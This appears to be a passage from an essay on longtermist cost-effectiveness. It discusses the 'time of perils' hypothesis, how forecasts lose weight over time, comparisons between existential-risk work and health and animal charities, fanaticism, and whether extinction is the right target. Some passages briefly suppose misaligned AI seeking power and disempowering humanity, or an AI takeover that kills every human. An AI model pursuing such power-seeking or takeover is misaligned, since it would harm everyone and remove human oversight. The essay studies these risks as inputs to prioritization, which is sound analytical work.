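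Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. That is the version Bernard takes up in Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*. In this version, the greatest present danger is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and aligned AI would later protect humanity from everything else. Bernard breaks the case into 18 premises, which he sorts into four groups:

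- **High risk now.** People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and will have strong reasons to deploy them. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and some misaligned systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Other dangers are serious but will not kill everyone first.
- **Low risk later.** Aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks and with misaligned AI. It stays aligned indefinitely, bad actors never control it, and no unforeseen danger appears.
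- **A large and good future.** AI produces a great deal of value, human lives are good, animals and digital minds do not fare too badly, and humanity meets no aliens.
- **A suitable ethics.** The value of separate lives adds up, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, or at least don't count for less and less the later they occur.

Several of these conditions are harder to meet than they look. An AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption without being able to stop it. Preventing anyone from making a biological weapon might take more surveillance than people would accept. An AI that followed the wishes of a broad public might never settle space, because the public might not want to.

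Bernard concludes that a low credence in this whole story is reasonable, and that anyone relying on it alone must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. But he does not defend a probability for any premise, and the story's overall probability is very sensitive to them. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the story would be 15% likely if each had a 90% chance of being true, and about 0.6% likely if each had a 75% chance. The premises are not independent, since an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics could probably restrain a rival AI too. They are also not all necessary. Bernard notes that settling space might make humanity safe without AI's help, and that one could discount every future life by 99% and still find the future immensely valuable.

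His list therefore shows how much the argument assumes, but not how likely its conclusion is to be true. He wrote that his aim "was not to debunk" it. Longtermists reply that a small credence in a safe future is enough when so much is at stake.

### How quickly forecasts lose their weight

Someone who accepts the time of perils may still wonder how far to trust a calculation about the year 8000. Bernard tried to measure this in Rethink Priorities' report on uncertainty over time. He took eight randomized trials from development economics, testing measures such as cash grants and deworming, whose long-run results were already known. Using a statistical model fitted to other data on how early outcomes relate to later ones, he predicted each trial's later results from its early ones and compared the predictions with what happened.

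To interpret the errors, he combined each forecast with a prior, the belief one holds before seeing any evidence. His prior is that an intervention probably does nothing and is as likely to do harm as good. The weight a forecast deserves is the prior's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the forecast's error. The prior's variance was 0.054 and the error's variance grew by about 0.0009 a year, so the weight falls slowly. In Bernard's preferred estimate, it reaches 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. With a weight of 1%, a forecast of 100 units of benefit should lead one to expect one unit.

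These figures are very uncertain. The trials covered at most 20 years, and the estimated growth in error was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bernard called it a "heroic assumption" that the trend continues indefinitely. When he let the error grow at an increasing or decreasing rate instead, the time until the weight fell to 10% ranged from 68 to 13,276 years.

A more basic problem is how the prior's variance changes with time. Bernard kept it constant for simplicity, but thought it probably grows, because people with no evidence are even less sure about distant effects than near ones. If it grew as fast as the error, forecasts would lose no weight, which is what one commenter on *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* expected. A commenter on Bernard's report argued that the variance should instead shrink, making distant forecasts lose weight even faster, because an action today can probably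 change much more in ten years than in ten million. The trials cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what to believe before seeing any data.

Even with Bernard's preferred weights, the largest values don't disappear. Applying the weights year by year to Muñoz Morán's time of perils with cubic growth would reduce 54,600 world-years to about 110, which is still equivalent to tens of trillions of dollars in health charity. The two models were not designed to work together, and the outside review expressed doubt that lessons from development trials carry over to other interventions. A project that helps humanity survive also differs from a cash grant, whose effects can fade. Bernard acknowledged this concern but thought his model could still represent survival as a stream of benefits over time.

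### Counting only the next few generations

In Rethink Priorities' post on the next few generations, Duffy avoided these problems by asking what risk reduction is worth if nothing after the next 120 to 180 years counts. She assumed that the population and quality of life stay close to present levels, and compared 12 hypothetical $100 million projects. She expressed their effects in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per $1 billion. The table shows four of the projects, from the most cautious to one she considered possible but not conservative. The last column gives DALYs averted per $1,000.

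| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |

Anti-malaria bednets averted 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. Projects that removed more than about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion were at least ten times as cost-effective as bednets, and the weakest project was slightly less cost-effective than bednets. Campaigns to free hens from cages averted 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 on welfare estimates close to Rethink Priorities' own, more than any risk-reduction project Duffy thought plausible. With much lower estimates of how much hens can suffer, the figure fell to 73, and several of the risk-reduction projects averted more.

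Some of her assumptions favor risk reduction. She assumes that every project does good on average, that a backfire never raises risk by more than a success would lower it, and that even the cautious projects have a 20% chance of some effect, compared with the 3% chance of success that Shiller's team gave its very large AI project. But she also ignores everyone born after the period ends, which counts heavily against risk reduction.

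Duffy's figures also allow an estimate of what the cut in Muñoz Morán's least favorable case would cost. A 0.01% relative cut in a yearly risk of 0.2229%, lasting five years, removes about 0.011 basis points of risk. Duffy's most cautious project removes 0.15 to 0.2 basis points per $1 billion, so at that rate the cut would cost about $55 million to $75 million. It would avert 3.4 million DALYs, or roughly 45 to 60 per $1,000. Risk reduction would then be two to three times as cost-effective as the best health charities, even with constant danger and no growth, but cage-free campaigns would be about twenty times as cost-effective as risk reduction on the higher estimate of hens' welfare.

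## What longtermists reply, and how Shiller answers

Bernard doubted the full story behind the time of perils, and the largest values in Muñoz Morán's table depend on a similar story. Most longtermists who replied argued that even a small chance that the story is true is enough, without trying to show that it is likely.

### Whether a small chance of a safe future is enough

Suppose someone is nearly sure that risk and yearly value will stay constant, but gives a small probability *p* to a time of perils with cubic growth. By Muñoz Morán's figures, lowering risk by 0.01% for five years is worth 0.000498 world-years in the first case and 54,600 in the second. The second case therefore adds *p* × 54,600 world-years to the expected value, which is more than 0.000498 unless *p* is below about one in 110 million.

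The favorable case could outweigh the constant case without making risk reduction outrank other causes. At the rate Duffy assumed for her most cautious project, this cut in risk would cost around $65 million. On the higher estimate of hens' welfare, cage-free campaigns could avert about 74 million DALYs, or 0.011 world-years, for the same money. The table shows the probability each version of the favorable case would need if all the remaining probability goes to constant risk and value.

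| Time of perils with | Value of the cut (world-years) | Probability needed to add 0.000498 world-years | Probability needed to match cage-free campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic growth, later risk 0.01% a year | 54,600 | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Cubic growth, later risk 0.1% a year | 6.5 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 600 |
| Cubic growth a thousand times slower, later risk 0.01% | 0.012 | 1 in 24 | About 90% |
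| No growth, later risk 0.01% | 0.00887 | 1 in 18 | Cannot match them |

A tiny credence is therefore enough only if it is a credence that both later risk will be very low and growth will be very fast. Most of the debate has been about the risk alone.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, replied to Thorstad that humanity could plausibly reach a lasting state of safety if it survives the next few centuries, so such a state can't be called vanishingly unlikely. Mathers (2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for a good answer to Thorstad in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. Mathers sees at least a 25% chance that risk would drop below one in 100,000 per century once settlers had founded some 60 colonies around different stars, because the speed of light makes it hard for one disaster to reach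 them all. Yet he sympathizes with Thorstad's suggestion that people should at some point stop trusting these estimates if they keep discovering ways the estimates could be wildly wrong.

A commenter raised the small-credence argument under Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Thorstad conceded that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would, on many assumptions, make risk reduction astronomically valuable. But he thought the form of the hypothesis mattered. Risk might fall ten-thousandfold within 200 years and never rise again, or it might fall but occasionally return to today's level. He found the permanent fall harder to justify without appealing to superintelligent AI, since there will be more dangerous technologies and reckless leaders after today's.

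How much flare-ups matter depends on how often they come. A crisis that recurs about every 2,200 years, with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone each time, adds an average risk of 0.01% a year. That would double the later risk in the first row of the table and reduce the value of the cut about sixteenfold, which still leaves thousands of world-years. If the crisis recurred every 220 years, the value would fall by a factor of around 10,000.

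Thorstad also thought the hypothesis started from a low prior. Few quantities in nature rise sharply, drop to almost nothing and stay there forever, so without a positive argument he might give it less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion. One in a billion would be below every threshold in the table. A commenter who thought even one in 100,000 was badly miscalibrated offered him a bet. Thorstad would lose $2,000 if he came to think the time of perils more likely than not within ten years, and win $1 otherwise. The commenter argued that anyone who accepts that risk has recently jumped has already accepted the surprising part, and that risk staying high forever would be no less strange than risk falling again. Another participant replied that if big changes are rare, one should expect present conditions to persist. The commenter then granted that priors might justify odds between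 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 against the hypothesis. Nobody in the exchange gave a reason for odds as long as a billion to one.

But Thorstad doesn't rely on this consideration alone. He imagines a longtermist who thinks the best long-term project is 10¹⁵ times better than the best short-term one. A credence of 10⁻⁵ in the time of perils reduces that advantage by five orders of magnitude, doubt about the moral theory by another, and the chance that the future will be bad by one more. He estimated that uncertainty about the time of perils could lower longtermists' value estimates by three to ten orders of magnitude. Muñoz Morán's most favorable case exceeds the least favorable by about eight orders of magnitude, so a reduction near the top of Thorstad's range would cancel the whole difference.

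### Whether probability falls as fast as value rises

Vasco Grilo, who often comments on effective altruism's cost-effectiveness estimates, raised a different objection to the small-credence argument. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' overview, Zach Stein-Perlman had suggested that if humanity survives the time of perils, it gains the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives. Grilo calculated that, with today's population and life expectancy, reaching that figure would require a long-run risk of 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. Stein-Perlman replied that he expected a far larger population and almost no risk, and that most of the value comes from the safest worlds, even if they are unlikely.

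Grilo suspected that people give similar probabilities to futures of 10⁵⁰ and 10⁷⁰ lives because they are reluctant to assign extremely low probabilities to events whose workings they don't understand well. He suggested using a power law instead. If the probability density falls with the square of the value, a future of exactly 10⁷⁰ lives is 10⁻⁴⁰ times as likely as one of exactly 10⁵⁰.

This example is less damaging than it looks. The range of futures near 10⁷⁰ lives is 10²⁰ times as wide as the range near 10⁵⁰, so the probability of a future in that range is lower by a factor of 10²⁰, but each such future is worth 10²⁰ times as much. These effects cancel, so every tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the expected value. Vast futures become negligible only if the probability falls faster than this. Grilo admitted that one could choose a different distribution, but its hard-to-define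 upper limit would then largely determine the answer. Shiller had given the same warning about arbitrary boundaries.

Grilo also doubted that anyone can make the vast futures more likely. Measured effects of health projects fade within decades, so he expects that preventing extinction in one year would mostly make slightly longer histories more likely. Muñoz Morán's formula rules this out, because it assumes that humanity faces the same later risks whether or not it needed help to survive a given year. One longtermist defended that assumption by comparing humanity to an infant. Preventing a death in infancy usually adds decades of life, because the dangerous period soon ends. The comparison depends on humanity being in a time of perils, so it can't be used to show that humanity is in one.

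A commenter named Pablo added that if the perils last only a few centuries, most of the total risk is near and so easier to reduce. Grilo replied that such rapid change would also make the results of any action harder to predict. He had been donating to a fund devoted to the long term, and denied only that such donations are astronomically better than donations to help animals.

### Whether the cross-cause model is too conservative

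Stein-Perlman's main complaint was about the CCM itself, which he feared would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. This worried him because the team planned to use the model to choose research projects. He later clarified that the true gap between causes is much smaller, since health and animal work also affects the far future. His 10²⁰ figure compared long-term work only with the near-term benefits that the model counts.

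A member of the team agreed that the model underestimates the value of the future but pointed out that users could extend the time horizon, have settlers travel near the speed of light, and place a quintillion minds around each star. In a footnote, the same person guessed that the expected value of surviving to the far future is infinite, if it isn't undefined.

Another commenter, calebp, found it difficult to enter such large numbers and thought the team underestimated how many people would keep its defaults. Shiller called the complaint about defaults fair and suggested offering several sets that reflect different people's views. He was less concerned about the size of the future. He wrote that anyone who expects enormous populations will get incredibly high returns on work to prevent extinction, but that whether this makes the work the obvious choice depends on how they feel about the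 risk, and bigger populations don't change the risk.

Suppose a project has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting extinction. If the future turns out to be 10²⁰ times as valuable as previously estimated, the project's expected value rises by the same factor, but its chance of success stays the same. A donor who ignores chances that small will ignore the project whatever the payoff. A donor who maximizes expected value would have funded it anyway, provided its expected value was already higher than that of the alternatives. Shiller's reply works for both donors but fails for many in between. Suppose a cautious donor squares every probability of success before multiplying it by the payoff, so that one in 100,000 counts as one in 10 billion. An extra factor of 10²⁰ far outweighs that discount, so the size of the future matters a great deal to this donor.

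Calebp also objected that some projects, such as those that help build an aligned superintelligence, could lower risk permanently rather than for the few decades the CCM assumes. Shiller suggested setting risk very low after the next century and treating the project as a small boost to the arrival of such a system, though he noted that one might not think either aligned superintelligence or extinction is inevitable.

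A lasting reduction in extinction risk can be worth much more than a temporary one. If value does not grow, the future is worth about 450 world-years at a constant risk of 0.2229% a year and about 10,000 at 0.01%. Raising the chance of moving to the lower risk now by one in a million would therefore be worth about 21 times as much as lowering the chance of extinction now by one in a million. Shiller acknowledged that the team had not tried to model changes of trajectory, which he thought could be hugely significant but were difficult to model with any confidence. The model also leaves out later harms. He agreed with a commenter that some measures, such as a pause in AI development, could lower risk now and raise it afterwards.

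Critics from the other direction pointed out that the CCM follows the effects of preventing extinction for a thousand years or more but takes the value of health work as given. One wanted the model to include the boost that cash transfers give a local economy, which is $2.50 of extra output per dollar given, by one estimate. Grilo thought the omission made comparisons between long-term and near-term projects nearly useless. Shiller replied that the team had counted the benefits people traditionally ascribe to each kind of work. He said that side effects are real, but that the choice of which ones to include could determine the answer.

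In the same discussion under Rethink Priorities' post, Grilo quoted an example from Shulman of how large such effects could once have been. Someone who saved a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when there were perhaps 7 million people, might have brought forward all later growth by 1/500,000 of a year. With 7 billion people alive, that is worth 14,000 life-years, or 700 times the 20 years the child could expect to gain.

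Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this helps health charities today. Delaying the settlement of space by a year wastes only about one ten-billionth of what humanity could eventually use. By that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as speeding up civilization by 10,000 years. Health work could still matter greatly in the long term if it changed the risk of extinction, but nobody in the discussion proposed a mechanism that Greenblatt found convincing.

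### Fanaticism

Shiller's appeal to attitudes toward risk has little force against someone who accepts fanaticism, the willingness to let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh any likely but modest good. The Forum author JackM made this point in his review, *Rethink’s CURVE Sequence*. He called the team's criticisms of risk reduction "a bit of a moot point" if fanaticism is acceptable, and asked for more research on whether it is. He added that aversion to risk also leads to bad decisions and doesn't even avoid fanaticism. The donor who squares probabilities is an example.

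JackM is uncertain which theory of choice is correct, so he weights each theory by its probability and picks the action with the highest overall expected moral value. He has the most credence in expected value maximization, and he reasons that if it makes risk reduction hugely valuable, that value will outweigh what the other theories recommend. This is fanaticism again, now at the level of theories, because a credence of 1% in maximization would support the same conclusion as 60% if the stakes were high enough, provided stakes can be compared across theories.

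Rethink Priorities has since tried to prevent this kind of swamping. The newer model behind its 2026 fund combines worldviews by nine methods and averages their recommendations. A team member also pointed out that caring about the far future doesn't always favor work on catastrophic risks. A very risk-averse donor who gives even 1% weight to effects more than 500 years away might avoid some of those projects, because they could backfire and do permanent harm.

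*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* goes further than JackM. It argues that even if risk never falls near zero, humanity could achieve immense value before it dies out, and that there is some chance of bringing about infinite value, which would outweigh everything else if fanaticism is true. But a bednet also has some chance of contributing to an infinite future, and infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Both options then have the same expected value, so choosing between them requires a further rule, such as preferring the option with the better chance of infinite value.

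The sequence convinced JackM that risk reduction may have overwhelming value only in a few unlikely scenarios. He would keep directing people toward it, though "with a bit more trepidation".

### Whether extinction is the right target

JackM also thought that Rethink Priorities had examined the wrong kind of existential risk. Extinction is permanent, but a humanity saved this year can still die out next year. He therefore wanted to find events that move the world from one lasting state to another, so that any improvement would last. For example, the first country to build human-level AI might lock in its values. The first conscious machines might multiply at whatever level of welfare they started with, and persist even if humans died out. Influencing either event could be astronomically valuable without changing the probability of extinction. He acknowledged that these scenarios depend on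 contentious assumptions too, and that a locked-in future could still end in extinction.

Simple arithmetic supports working on more than survival. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, removing all the risk would multiply the expected value of the future by only 1.25. If the average future in which humanity survives would achieve a tenth of its potential value, achieving all of it would multiply the expected value by ten. These figures compare the sizes of the two problems, but not how much of either a donor could solve.

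In March 2025 the Forum held a week of debate on the choice. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. "Our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth. MacAskill pointed out that, under this definition, it would not count as extinction if AI killed every human and built its own civilization. Most work on AI safety would then count as improving the future, even though people usually present it as preventing extinction.

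The wording affected the votes. One participant ignored the definition because it was so far from ordinary usage. Tremlett suggested counting an AI takeover as extinction if the AI had no moral value, and Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgment into the question. The estimated risk also depends on the definition. In his earlier exchange with Grilo, Greenblatt had guessed that existential risk from all causes was about 30%, but that the chance that nobody would be left who could use the universe's resources was only about 0.1%.

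During the debate week, Shiller's team proposed a wider model than the CCM, covering both how long the future lasts and how good it is. The model would track how long an intervention's effects on either one persist. Lengthening the future and improving it can conflict, since a worldwide dictator might be better equipped to survive the coming decades but less likely to create a future worth having. The proposal did not estimate which of the two aims additional money would serve better.

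Shiller gave his answer on 17 March. He wrote that people in general have reason to worry about extinction and that the problem might prove unreal or insoluble, so he doubted how much one more person could achieve. He thought few people were working out how to reach a worthwhile future, and he saw many places where thoughtful people could influence decisions that would effectively lock in a trajectory. When someone objected that nearly every political movement tries to improve the future, Shiller replied that they mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. He said far more people were considering how to reach human-level AI than how to live through a time when it is commonplace, and he thought the gap between the two might be short.

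His argument rests on neglectedness, and several participants in Tremlett's thread answered that the neglected work might also be intractable. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much harder. Another thought extinction was one of the very few things we can affect that would have lasting consequences. Tremlett was also reluctant to shape the future beyond making sure it exists, because a vision that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad now. Others denied that survival is clearly good, given how people treat farmed animals and might treat digital minds. This doubt weakens the case for preventing extinction but strengthens the case for improving the future, if that is possible.

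Whether anyone can shape the far future depends partly on whether lock-in is possible. Greenblatt and Grilo discussed a global dictatorship that would control more than 80% of civilization's resources for over 10 billion years. Greenblatt put the probability of such permanence at around 5%, given what AI might make possible, and Grilo at around one in a million. Grilo added that he couldn't say which form of government would be better so far in the future.
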